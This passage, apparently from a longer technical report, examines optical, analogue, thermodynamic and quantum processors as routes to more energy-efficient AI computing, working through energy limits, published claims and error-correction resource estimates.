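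All of this assumes that engineers could make billions of uniform junctions from the new material. The record so far is discouraging. YBa2Cu3O7, discovered to be a superconductor in 1987, works at up to 93 kelvin, where cooling is far cheaper, yet most digital superconducting circuits still use niobium at about 4 kelvin.

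## Optical, analogue and thermodynamic processors

A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching dozens or hundreds of logic gates. Optical, analogue and thermodynamic processors instead use a physical process that follows the same equation as the calculation. Light beams falling on one detector add up, and so do currents flowing into one wire. A circuit disturbed by thermal noise moves randomly among its possible states, so it can supply random samples that a digital chip would have to compute. One such process can replace a million separate multiplications, and the Landauer limit then applies only to the results the machine reads out.

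Most of the difficulty is getting numbers in and out of these processors. The numbers usually start and finish in digital memory, and converting them for the processor and back can use more energy than the calculation.

### Multiplying with light

An optical processor can shine N beams of light through a mask to multiply a list of N numbers by an N × N matrix. Each beam's brightness is proportional to one number in the list. Lenses spread each beam over one column of the mask, where the transparency of each cell represents one entry in the matrix. A cell that lets through 30% of the light multiplies by 0.3. Other lenses gather the light from each row onto one detector, which adds the products. All N² multiplications happen in the time light takes to cross the device.

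Optical chips often use a mesh of interferometers instead of a mask. Each interferometer splits two incoming beams, delays the light on one path by an adjustable fraction of a wavelength and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves through each output. Two meshes with a row of attenuators between them can represent any matrix, apart from an overall scale. The matrix can include negative numbers because light waves can cancel each other.

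Energy per multiplication falls as the matrix grows, because multiplying a vector by an N-by-N matrix takes N² multiplications but only N conversions into light and N back. If each conversion uses 1 picojoule (10^-12 joules), the conversions use 200 femtojoules per multiplication with a 10-by-10 matrix and 2 femtojoules with a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. A multiplication and its addition count as two operations, so if nothing else used any energy, the larger matrix would allow 10^15 FLOP per joule, or 10^24 FLOP/s on one gigawatt, a hundred times today's figure.

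This calculation assumes that the matrix stays in place. Loading a new one takes N² more conversions, so the processor has to use each matrix many times. That works for a language model's learned weights, but less well for attention, the step that relates each word to earlier ones, because its matrices change with every input.

Live Science's *Scientists say they've eliminated a major AI bottleneck* describes a method, published in Nature Photonics in November 2025, that multiplies two matrices with one burst of laser light. The amplitude and phase of the light carry the numbers, and the multiplication itself needs no extra power. But two N×N matrices hold 2N² numbers and their product holds N², so the method still needs 3N² conversions. A processor that loads one matrix and sends the other through it row by row needs the same number. The new method therefore saves time but not conversion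 energy. One of its developers estimates that major AI platforms could adopt it within three to five years.

### Photon noise and the rest of the system

Even with perfect converters, an optical processor would need a minimum amount of light. Light arrives as photons, and a detector that receives n of them on average typically counts about √n more or fewer, a variation called shot noise. To distinguish 256 levels, or 8 bits, the error should be no more than 1/256 of the total, so each detector needs about 256², or 65,536, photons. At the infrared wavelength common in telecommunications, these photons carry 8.4 femtojoules.

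The minimum number of photons applies only to the total light on each detector, so it is divided among the products the detector adds. If each detector adds a thousand products, 8-bit results need at least about 66 photons, or 8.4 attojoules, per multiplication, and 4-bit results need an average of a quarter of a photon. At the 8-bit minimum, one gigawatt would allow 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP/s, about 24,000 times today's figure.

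Complete systems fall far short of that. In April 2025, the company Lightmatter described in Nature a processor that ran the image-recognition network ResNet and the language model BERT with nearly the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of laser light. That is about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s on one gigawatt, which is about half the 16-bit figure for NVIDIA's Rubin. The true efficiency is slightly lower, because lasers use more electricity than they emit as light.

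Other optical systems have reached higher speeds on easier tasks. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports 262 trillion operations per second, four times Lightmatter's rate. The system recognised handwritten digits with 92.14% accuracy, 1.55% lower than the same network running in software. By comparison, a single Blackwell Ultra GPU is rated at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

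Light accounts for little of the energy an optical processor uses. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) finds that converters and modulators account for most of it unless the processor reuses each converted number many times or works at lower precision or speed. Moving data to and from memory often takes more energy than the optical calculation. *LightMat-HP* (2026), which describes an optical multiplier with adjustable precision, attributes most of the overhead to the interfaces and digital logic. The multiplier's light modulators cover 345 square millimetres, about 29% of the system's area. Ordinary optical parts cannot shrink as transistors did, because they must be roughly as large as the wavelength of the light.

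### The University of Pennsylvania's all-light switch

Optical processors must also perform the nonlinear steps between the layers of a neural network, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so most optical chips convert the signal to electricity for this step and then back to light. In 2026, Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, announced a switch that avoids this conversion and uses about 4 × 10^-15 joules.

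The switch is a tiny optical cavity coupled to a semiconductor one molecular layer thick. Light in the cavity combines with excited electrons to form exciton-polaritons, which interact with each other far more strongly than photons do. A strong pulse disrupts this combination, which changes the wavelengths the cavity transmits.

*Strongly nonlinear nanocavity exciton-polaritons in gate-tunable monolayer semiconductors* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) shows that the figure of 4 femtojoules was inferred. The laser pulses covered a much wider range of wavelengths than the cavity could accept, so most of their energy was wasted. The researchers calculated that well-matched pulses would need at most a tenth as much energy. They also ran the device at 4 kelvin, where removing each joule of heat takes about 300 joules of energy.

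| Event | Energy (attojoules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.0029 | 1 |
| Switching one modern transistor | 30–50 | 10,000–17,000 |
| Pennsylvania switch, matched pulse | 4,000 | 1.4 million |
| Pennsylvania switch, pulses actually used | at least 40,000 | at least 14 million |
| Matched pulse with cooling, if all the light becomes heat | 1.2 million | 420 million |

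The optical switch therefore needs about a hundred times as much energy as a transistor, not counting the energy used for cooling. Perkowitz puts the switching energy of a modern transistor in the femtojoule range, which would make the two roughly equal, but that figure probably includes some wiring. An optical switch cited in *Ultrafast, low-energy, all-optical switch in polariton waveguides* (2021) had already used less than 1 femtojoule, so 4 femtojoules is not a record for light. Wang and colleagues claim the record only for polaritons in two-dimensional semiconductors.

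The switch's main use, though, would be in optical neural networks rather than as a replacement for transistors. A network would need one switch per output, not one per multiplication, and each switch would replace a conversion to electronics and back. If the conversion takes 1 picojoule each way, the switch would cut the energy from 2 picojoules to 4 femtojoules, a 500-fold saving. But cooling raises the switch's energy use to as much as 1.2 picojoules, which would cancel most of the saving. A useful version would have to work at much higher temperatures or with much less light.

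Speed is also a problem, because the cavity responds within picoseconds but can take hundreds of picoseconds to recover fully. That would limit it to a few gigahertz, about the clock rate of an ordinary chip. Wang and colleagues suspect that defects in the semiconductor slow the recovery. They expect better materials and cavities to lower the switching energy by several orders of magnitude, perhaps to the energy of fewer than ten photons. *Femtosecond switching of strong light-matter interactions in microcavities with two-dimensional semiconductors* (2024) notes that a lithium niobate device already combines femtojoule energies with femtosecond speeds, but it is millimetres long, too large to pack densely on a chip.

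### Multiplying inside a memory array

Analogue electronics can do the same multiplication with currents. The usual design is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and the conductance of each cell stores one weight. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and the currents entering a wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). If two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and their cells on one column have conductances of 30 and 10 microsiemens, the column carries 3 + 2 = 5 microamps. The circuit can represent a negative weight with two cells by subtracting one cell's current from the other's.

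The larger benefit is that the weights never move, which saves the energy a conventional chip uses to fetch them from memory. Digital chips can get part of this benefit by placing memory next to each arithmetic unit. Perkowitz reports that a recent version of Intel's Loihi chip tripled the throughput of matrix multiplication on half the energy of a standard GPU.

Claims for in-memory computing often use an old GPU as the baseline. *ASSERT* (2026) cites a design, AIG-CIM, that is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's RTX 3090 when it runs diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card from 2020, rated at 350 watts and about 36 teraFLOPS with 32-bit numbers, or about 10^11 FLOP per joule. A hundredfold gain would bring that to 10^13 FLOP per joule, the peak efficiency of new GPUs at 4-bit precision.

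Thermal noise in an analogue processor changes from one reading to the next, so averaging repeated readings reduces it. Averaging does not remove errors that persist between readings. A cell may miss its intended conductance when the machine writes the weight, or drift away from it over days, and wire resistance reduces the voltage that reaches distant cells. In a diffusion model, such errors can accumulate because every step uses the same faulty weights. *ASSERT* tries to limit their effect by changing how much fresh randomness the model adds at each step.

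### What each extra bit costs

Precision is expensive in analogue circuits because the signal has to stand out from the noise. Suppose a wire with capacitance C carries voltages between 0 and V, and the circuit must distinguish 2^b levels. The levels are V/2^b apart. Thermal noise on the wire is about √(kT/C), so keeping the noise within one level requires

CV² ≥ kT × 4^b

The left side is the energy the circuit draws to charge the wire, so each extra bit quadruples the energy needed. Shot noise follows the same rule, because halving the relative error takes four times as many photons. A telecommunications photon carries about 31 kT, so light needs about 31 times as much energy as the electronic minimum.

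| Precision of the result | Levels | Electronic minimum (femtojoules) | Optical minimum (femtojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.0011 | 0.033 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 0.27 | 8.4 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 69 | 2,150 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 18,000 | 550,000 |

Going from 4 to 8 bits therefore raises the minimum energy for analogue computation 256-fold, but raises the energy a digital multiplier uses only about fourfold.

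These minimums are for a whole sum, so a large matrix spreads them over many multiplications. Even so, the exact total of a thousand products of 4-bit numbers can need 18 bits. Reading it would take at least 285 femtojoules per multiplication, more than the roughly 190 femtojoules a Blackwell Ultra uses for a 4-bit multiplication and addition at its peak rate. Analogue machines can save energy only because neural networks often work well with a rounded total.

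A machine can also gain precision digitally by splitting each 8-bit number into two 4-bit halves, doing four low-precision multiplications and combining the results in ordinary logic. That replaces a 256-fold increase with roughly a fourfold one, but it adds conversions and digital circuits. For AI developers who already use 4-bit arithmetic, analogue processors are a plausible way to run finished models. They are less suited to training, which usually needs higher precision and changes the weights constantly.

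### Sampling with thermal noise

Thermodynamic computers use noise to calculate. The probability that a physical system at temperature T is in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so the system spends more time in states with less energy. A designer who controls the energies can therefore choose the distribution the system samples from.

The startup Extropic builds its machines from p-bits, transistor circuits whose outputs flip at random between a high and a low voltage. Resistors add up the influence of each p-bit's neighbours to give a total, s, by the same two laws as in a memory array. The p-bit is high with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), which is 50% when s is 0, 88% when s is 1 and 12% when s is −1. After enough rounds of updates, the grid's pattern is a sample from the chosen distribution. P-bits that are not neighbours can update at the same time, so the chip alternates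 between two halves of the grid, arranged like the black and white squares of a chessboard.

The number of rounds can be very large. If an energy barrier separates two groups of likely patterns, such as shirts and shoes, the time to cross it grows roughly as e^(barrier/kT). A 10 kT barrier multiplies the time by about 22,000, and a 20 kT barrier by nearly 500 million. Better models of real data tend to have higher barriers, and these held back earlier machines of this type.

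*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by splitting the work into several simpler distributions. Each one removes some noise from the previous one's output, as in a diffusion model, so no single step has to cross a high barrier.

### Extropic's 10,000-fold claim

Jelinčič and colleagues, most of whom work at Extropic, estimate that such a machine could generate images as well as a GPU while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Their estimate is for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, which they reduced to black and white. They measured quality by how closely the statistics of the generated images matched those of real ones.

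| Part of the comparison | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit | 350 attojoules | Measured on a chip |
| Update of a complete cell | 1–2 femtojoules | Physical model |
| One denoising step (4,900 cells, 250 rounds) | 1.6 nanojoules | Physical model |
| Image quality | Similar to GPU models | Simulated on GPUs |
| NVIDIA A100 GPU | 19.5 teraFLOPS at 400 watts | Manufacturer's rating |

Eight denoising steps would take about 13 nanojoules. Simulating the same grid on the A100 would take about 10^-4 joules, nearly 8,000 times as much, and a small conventional image generator would need a similar amount.

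The baseline favours Extropic's design. The A100 dates from 2020, and its 19.5 teraFLOPS rating is for 32-bit numbers. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the A100's 16-bit peak as 312 teraFLOPS, which would cut the saving to about 600-fold. The saving would be about 45-fold against the 4-bit peak of a Blackwell Ultra. These lower figures probably understate the saving, because small models rarely reach a GPU's peak rate. In the researchers' own tests, the A100 used 1.5 to 4 times as much energy as its rating implied.

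Jelinčič and colleagues also say that their model almost certainly underestimates the energy a complete device would use, though usually by less than a factor of ten. For example, it leaves out the circuits that would make the resistors adjustable. The study has since appeared in the journal npj Unconventional Computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, but the 10,000-fold figure is still an estimate.

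A larger chip should provide a better test. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announces Z1, which has 269,568 p-bits, samples more than 50 million times a second and uses less than one watt. If every p-bit updated 50 million times a second and the chip used the full watt, each update would use 74 femtojoules, roughly 40 to 70 times the modelled figure. The real figure could be much lower, since Extropic gives only a minimum sampling rate and a maximum power. The company plans early access in 2027 and now promises gains of up to 10,000-fold only "for the right workloads".

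The claimed gain is much smaller for language models. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates that a model similar to a transformer, the type behind today's chatbots, would be over 100 times as energy-efficient on Z1 chips as on an H100. The design uses 4-bit weights, connects each output to only four inputs, and relies on conventional programmable chips for the work that Z1 cannot do. If the gain held on real hardware, it would equal nearly fourteen years of ordinary progress in chip efficiency, but newer GPUs are already more efficient than the H100, so the gain over them would be smaller.

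### Normal Computing and ARIA's programme

Normal Computing, another startup, began with linear algebra. When heat shakes a weight on a spring, the average square of the weight's displacement is kT divided by the spring's stiffness, so measuring the displacement over time gives the reciprocal of the stiffness. If many springs are linked, their stiffnesses form a matrix, and how their displacements vary together gives the inverse of that matrix. Inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation and is common in engineering and statistics, though today's language models rarely need it.

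Normal built an electrical version from eight linked circuits. According to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*, natural noise was too weak to drive them, so the researchers added artificial noise, which used energy. The prototype therefore showed that the method works, but not that it saves energy. Normal calculates that a much larger version would be faster and more efficient than digital hardware.

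Precision is hard to achieve here as well. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that the machine must average either many separate runs or one long one. The error falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of independent samples. Measuring a single spring's shaking to within 1% takes about 20,000 samples, and each extra bit of precision takes four times as many. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026) derive general limits on the combination of energy, time and error. Driving the circuit optimally requires already knowing the answer, so they propose methods that come close without it.

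Normal's newer chip, CN101, is meant to run diffusion models and is part of the Scaling Compute programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) says the team created the chip in June 2025 and first tested it successfully that August. The often-repeated thousandfold gain in energy efficiency is a target in Normal's roadmap, not a result from CN101, and ARIA says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. The agency has committed another £50 million to a laboratory where startups can test their AI hardware.

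CN101 also uses digital processing, which is easier to scale up than the analogue board but loses some of the directness that made the original idea attractive. Quanta Magazine reports that outside experts have not yet assessed CN101.

The largest figures in this field come from simulations. Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory simulated a noisy circuit that reconstructs an image from static, and estimated that it would release about 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network. In related work, he and Corneel Casert simulated a network that classified 93% of handwritten digits correctly, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that present designs are only as capable as the small neural networks of around 1990.

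### When nine-tenths of the work becomes free

A processor that makes one part of a calculation almost free leaves the cost of everything else. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about time in 1967, and it works equally well for energy. If the new hardware handles a share f of the original energy use and does that part s times as efficiently, the total gain is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

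With f at 90%, the remaining 10% soon dominates.

| Gain on the 90% | Energy left, out of 100 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 | 9.2-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 0.009 + 10 = 10.009 | 9.99-fold |
| Free | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10-fold |

A thousandfold total gain in energy efficiency would require the new hardware to replace components that account for at least 99.9% of the original energy use. GPUs use about 40% of the power in data centres, so even GPUs that used no power would bring only a 1.7-fold gain if the rest stayed the same. The gain would be somewhat larger if less heat also reduced the power needed for cooling.

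At Extropic, Jelinčič and colleagues generated small colour photographs by combining their simulated sampler with a conventional neural network that translates between images and random bits. This network was about a tenth the size of the one needed by a purely conventional generator of the same quality. The total energy saving was therefore about tenfold, even though the sampler used very little energy.

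Developers could raise the tenfold ceiling by changing the algorithm. Jelinčič and colleagues argue that today's models became dominant partly because they suit GPUs, and that different hardware would have favoured different models. If a redesign cut the conventional part from 10% of the original energy to 1%, the ceiling would rise to a hundredfold. But the gain would depend on whether the redesigned model was as capable as the one it replaced. Extropic has only begun to study this question for language models with so few connections.

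## Quantum computers

The substrates discussed so far would make each step of a calculation faster or use less energy. A quantum computer's steps are much slower than a transistor's, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, judges that this is unlikely to change. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer steps. The reduction is enormous for a few problems, but nobody has found one large enough to matter for most of what AI systems do today.

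### Amplitudes and interference

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system with two states that stand for 0 and 1, such as two energy levels of an ion. Each state has an amplitude, and the chance of measuring the qubit in that state is the square of the amplitude's size. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, so they can cancel.

One common gate turns a 0 into a combination with amplitude 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 for 1, so a measurement would give each result half the time. It turns a 1 into a combination with amplitude 0.71 for 0 and −0.71 for 1. If the gate acts twice on a 0, each result can come about in two ways. The two ways of reaching 0 contribute 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The two ways of reaching 1 contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The qubit is therefore certain to be 0 again, whereas a coin tossed twice is as random as a coin tossed once. Physicists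 use the term interference for this adding and cancelling of amplitudes.

A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones, and a single operation can change all of them. A quantum computer can therefore check a combination of a million candidates in the time it takes to check one, which is why many people believe it tries every answer at once. But a measurement returns only one candidate, at random, and the chance that it is the right one is still one in a million. Even enthusiasts accept this limit. In the essay *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026), a particle physicist and the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, stress that only a comparatively small number of bits can go into the machine or come out.

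A useful algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel before anyone measures. For most problems, nobody knows how to arrange that.

### Which problems need fewer steps

Factoring shows how interference can work. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and list the remainders. They run 1, 7, 4, 13 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the size RSA encryption commonly uses, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm computes the remainders for a combination of all exponents, then makes the amplitudes add up only at values that reveal the period.

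The number of steps Shor's algorithm takes to factor an integer grows only polynomially with the integer's length, while the number for every known classical method grows much faster. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, but *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) treats the algorithm's proven efficiency, together with the long failure to find a comparable classical method, as strong evidence of a quantum advantage.

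Quantum computers offer a similar gain in simulating quantum systems, for a simpler reason. Describing a system of 50 interacting two-state parts takes about 10^15 amplitudes, which would fill 18 petabytes of ordinary memory, and adding ten more parts multiplies that by about a thousand. A quantum computer needs only about one qubit per part.

The gains for linear algebra depend on more conditions. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm that can solve N linear equations in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of N. But the answer is a quantum state whose amplitudes hold the solution, so reading all N values takes at least N measurements. The speedup also requires that small changes in the equations cause only small changes in the solution, and that the computer can access the equations' coefficients quickly.

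| Problem | Best known gain in steps | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Exponential over known methods | No fast classical method exists |
| Change of a quantum system over time | Exponential over known general methods | The starting state is easy to prepare |
| Linear equations | Exponential in special cases | Data are easy to load and a summary of the answer is enough |
| Optimisation | Usually quadratic | Larger gains need special structure |
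| Unstructured search | Quadratic | None, but it cannot be improved |

Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy quantum algorithms with some scaling advantage. According to Lupa.cz's *Kvantový procesor s tisíci qubity, oprava AI modelů bez přetrénování, hybridní qubity*, a review by researchers from Google, Microsoft, MIT and elsewhere found 24 problems with a plausible case for a large gain. The researchers warn that preparing the data, correcting errors and reading out the result could cancel out the gain for many of these problems.

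### Grover's search and the proof of its limit

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm finds one marked item among N. All N amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each step flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four items, the amplitudes start at 0.5. After the flip, three are 0.5 and one is −0.5, so the average is 0.25. The reflection changes the three to 0 and the marked one to 1, so a single look at the list finds the item with certainty. In a longer list, each step raises the marked amplitude by about 2/√N at first, and the search takes about 0.79√N steps, or 785 for a million items.

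Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can need fewer than some fixed multiple of √N steps. Their argument compares two runs of the same algorithm, one on a list with no marked item and one on a list where item x is marked. The runs can diverge only when the algorithm looks at x. If its t-th look gives x an amplitude a_t, that look separates the two quantum states by at most 2|a_t|. The steps between looks cannot widen the separation, because quantum evolution is linear and preserves the distance between states. (A later section covers hypothetical changes to quantum mechanics that would remove this restriction.)

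In each look, the squared amplitudes of the N items add up to at most 1, so over T looks they add up to at most T. Some item must therefore receive no more than T/N in total. For that item, the separation after T looks is at most

2(|a_1| + … + |a_T|) ≤ 2√(T × T/N) = 2T/√N

Two states are perfectly distinguishable only when their separation is √2, so an algorithm that always tells the two lists apart needs at least 0.71√N looks. Grover's method is close to that minimum, and Christof Zalka later proved that no method can use fewer looks than Grover's.

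The proof applies to searches where checking candidates is the only way to learn anything about the answer. Real problems often have structure that a better algorithm could exploit. These include the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check but which no known algorithm, classical or quantum, can solve quickly. The proof rules out a quantum computer solving them quickly by search alone.

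### When a quadratic speed-up breaks even

Suppose ordinary hardware checks r_c candidates a second and a quantum computer checks r_q. Searching N candidates takes the first N/r_c seconds and the second about √N/r_q. The two times are equal when √N is r_c/r_q, and by then the quantum computer has been running for

T = r_c / r_q² seconds

| Ordinary rate, r_c | Quantum rate, r_q | Break-even time |
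|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^6 | 17 minutes |
| 10^15 | 10^4 | 4 months |
| 10^15 | 10^3 | about 30 years |
| 10^22 | 10^4 | 3 million years |

A single Blackwell Ultra GPU could check 10^15 candidates a second if each check took fifteen 4-bit operations. The last row compares one quantum computer with a gigawatt of chips that check one candidate per operation. The quantum rate is squared because a slower quantum computer takes longer over each step and also needs a larger problem before its savings in steps make up for its lower speed.

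At the break-even point, the quantum computer only matches the ordinary hardware. To finish ten times sooner, it needs a problem that takes it ten times the break-even time. If the ordinary hardware performs 10^15 operations per second and the quantum computer 10^4, a tenfold gain requires a run of more than three years, and a thousandfold gain more than 300 years. Better chips would also lengthen the break-even time. The 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think possible in silicon would raise it from four months to 63 years.

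Adding more quantum computers helps less than adding more chips. If a hundred quantum computers split a list evenly and search it, they finish only ten times sooner than one would.

### Error correction makes each step slow

Quantum computers are slow mainly because their parts are unreliable. A good physical qubit makes an error about once in a thousand operations, so a long calculation has to spread each logical qubit, the unit the program works with, over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits to find errors without disturbing the stored information. The standard method, the surface code, arranges the physical qubits in a grid. As the grid gets wider, the error rate falls exponentially, while the number of qubits grows as the square of the width. In a deliberately simple example, *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives*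 (2026) uses a 27-by-27 grid of 729 physical qubits for each of 4,096 logical qubits, about 3 million physical qubits in all.

Logic is slower than storage in an error-corrected quantum computer. Each Toffoli gate, which reversible computers also use, needs a specially prepared quantum state that the machine has to distil from several noisier ones. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one Toffoli gate takes 165 rounds of error correction, or about 170 microseconds on superconducting hardware. An ordinary chip does the equivalent with a few transistors in under a nanosecond.

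If checking a candidate takes only 100 Toffoli gates, the quantum computer checks about 59 candidates a second. Babbush and colleagues allow a single ordinary processor core 33 nanoseconds for the same check, which gives a break-even time of 2.4 hours. With 3,000 cores, it becomes a year. They also work through a more realistic case, simulated annealing, an optimisation method that gradually settles into good solutions:

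| Speed-up | One core | 1,000-fold parallelism | Millionfold parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for annealing, and the other two show how much a better algorithm would help. Even with Toffoli gates a hundred times faster, the break-even time against a classical computer with thousandfold parallelism would still be 32 days. A quartic speed-up would cut the break-even time to half an hour on the existing hardware, but such speed-ups exist for only a few problems.

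*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reaches the same conclusion with assumptions that favour quantum computers. Its hypothetical quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per gate and performs 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers a second. A special-purpose chip the size of a 2020 GPU would perform 550 trillion. If each check took one multiplication, a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up would break even with the chip after about two months. For it to break even within a million seconds (about twelve days), each check could use no more than 68 single-bit logic operations, which is too few for any serious problem. A cubic speed-up would allow 12.5 million operations per check.

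### The machines of late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 barium ions, has the lowest published error rates. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) reports a typical physical error rate of about 8 in 10,000 per two-qubit gate. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (September 2026) reported an error-correcting code that uses ten physical qubits for each logical qubit. Stored information had about 46 errors per million rounds of correction.

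A month later, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) described a larger code on the same machine. Part of the improvement came from laser pulses that make ions usable again after they leave the qubit's energy levels. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives the error rate as 5 per million rounds, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip.

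The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell about twelvefold when the logical qubit grew from 7 physical qubits to 19, and twelvefold again at 37. Based on this, Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could supply 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. The arithmetic works if the twelvefold reduction continues for six or seven more steps, to codes of roughly 270 to 330 physical qubits. Nobody has tested codes of that size on this hardware.

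Storing information is also easier than computing with it. A simple operation between two logical qubits on Helios failed about once in 14,000 uses. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical advantage, including in chemistry and materials science, will take 10^9 to 10^12 operations. Trapped ions are also slow. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a Toffoli gate on a large ion machine would take 17 milliseconds, 100 times as long as on superconducting qubits. The break-even time for a quadratic speed-up grows with the square of the gate time, so it would be 10,000 times longer on the ion machine, rising from their estimate of 2.4 hours to almost three years.

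IBM's largest experiment has more logical qubits but weaker protection. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run 70 logical qubits through 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, another demanding type of gate, in about 15 minutes. The underlying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), reports a total of only 76 physical qubits. With so few extra qubits, the machine could mostly detect errors rather than correct them, and the researchers discarded the runs in which it found one. They certified a fidelity, or closeness to the ideal quantum state, of at least 0.349 for the remaining runs. Discarding runs doesn't work for long calculations, because the share of clean runs shrinks exponentially with length. The task, drawing samples from a complicated distribution, was chosen for its difficulty and has no direct use in AI.

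According to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*, the US Department of Energy's target for the end of 2028 is 100 logical qubits and 100,000 difficult operations, about 230 times as many operations as IBM has shown. Quantinuum and IBM plan fault-tolerant machines, which correct their errors well enough for long calculations, for 2029. Dan Olds, whose analysis for The Register appears in El Balad's *الحوسبة الكمومية تحتاج خمس سنوات على الأقل للتفوق على الحواسيب الفائقة*, thinks quantum computers are at least five years from doing useful work better than supercomputers.

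### What it would take to break RSA

Factoring has little to do with AI, but it is the problem for which researchers have most carefully calculated how large a quantum computer must be. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) lowers it further, though the two RSA-2048 designs it analyzes in detail need more qubits than the title's figure, about 67,000 and 102,000.

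The lowest of these estimates for RSA, from the company Alice & Bob, is in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). It is based on superconducting circuits designed so that a 0 very rarely flips to a 1, which leaves mainly one type of error to correct.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
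| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* | under 1 million | under a week |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, flips about once a century | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, flips about once an hour | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days |

The hundred-year figure is far beyond anything measured. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly notes that two other designs, with around 100,000 qubits or fewer, rely on connections between distant qubits that nobody has demonstrated in superconducting devices. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) objects that published estimates give single figures based on optimistic error rates, even though the resources needed rise steeply as the error rate approaches the highest rate a code can tolerate. Still, much of the fall in estimates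 since 2019 came from better algorithms and codes, which do not depend on future hardware.

The Alice & Bob design performs about 760 million Toffoli gates in 7.84 hours, or about 27,000 a second, which is four to five times the rate Babbush and colleagues assumed. At that rate, a quadratic speed-up would break even about twenty times sooner. The break-even time for their annealing example with thousandfold parallelism would fall from 880 years to about 42.

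### Training and running AI models

Quantum computers are far too slow at the ordinary arithmetic that AI data centres perform. Even if the machine imagined by Hoefler and colleagues used only one watt, as many of them as a gigawatt could power would together perform about 10^13 multiplications a second, a billionth of what today's chips deliver with the same power. A quantum computer could help AI only through an algorithm that avoids most of that arithmetic.

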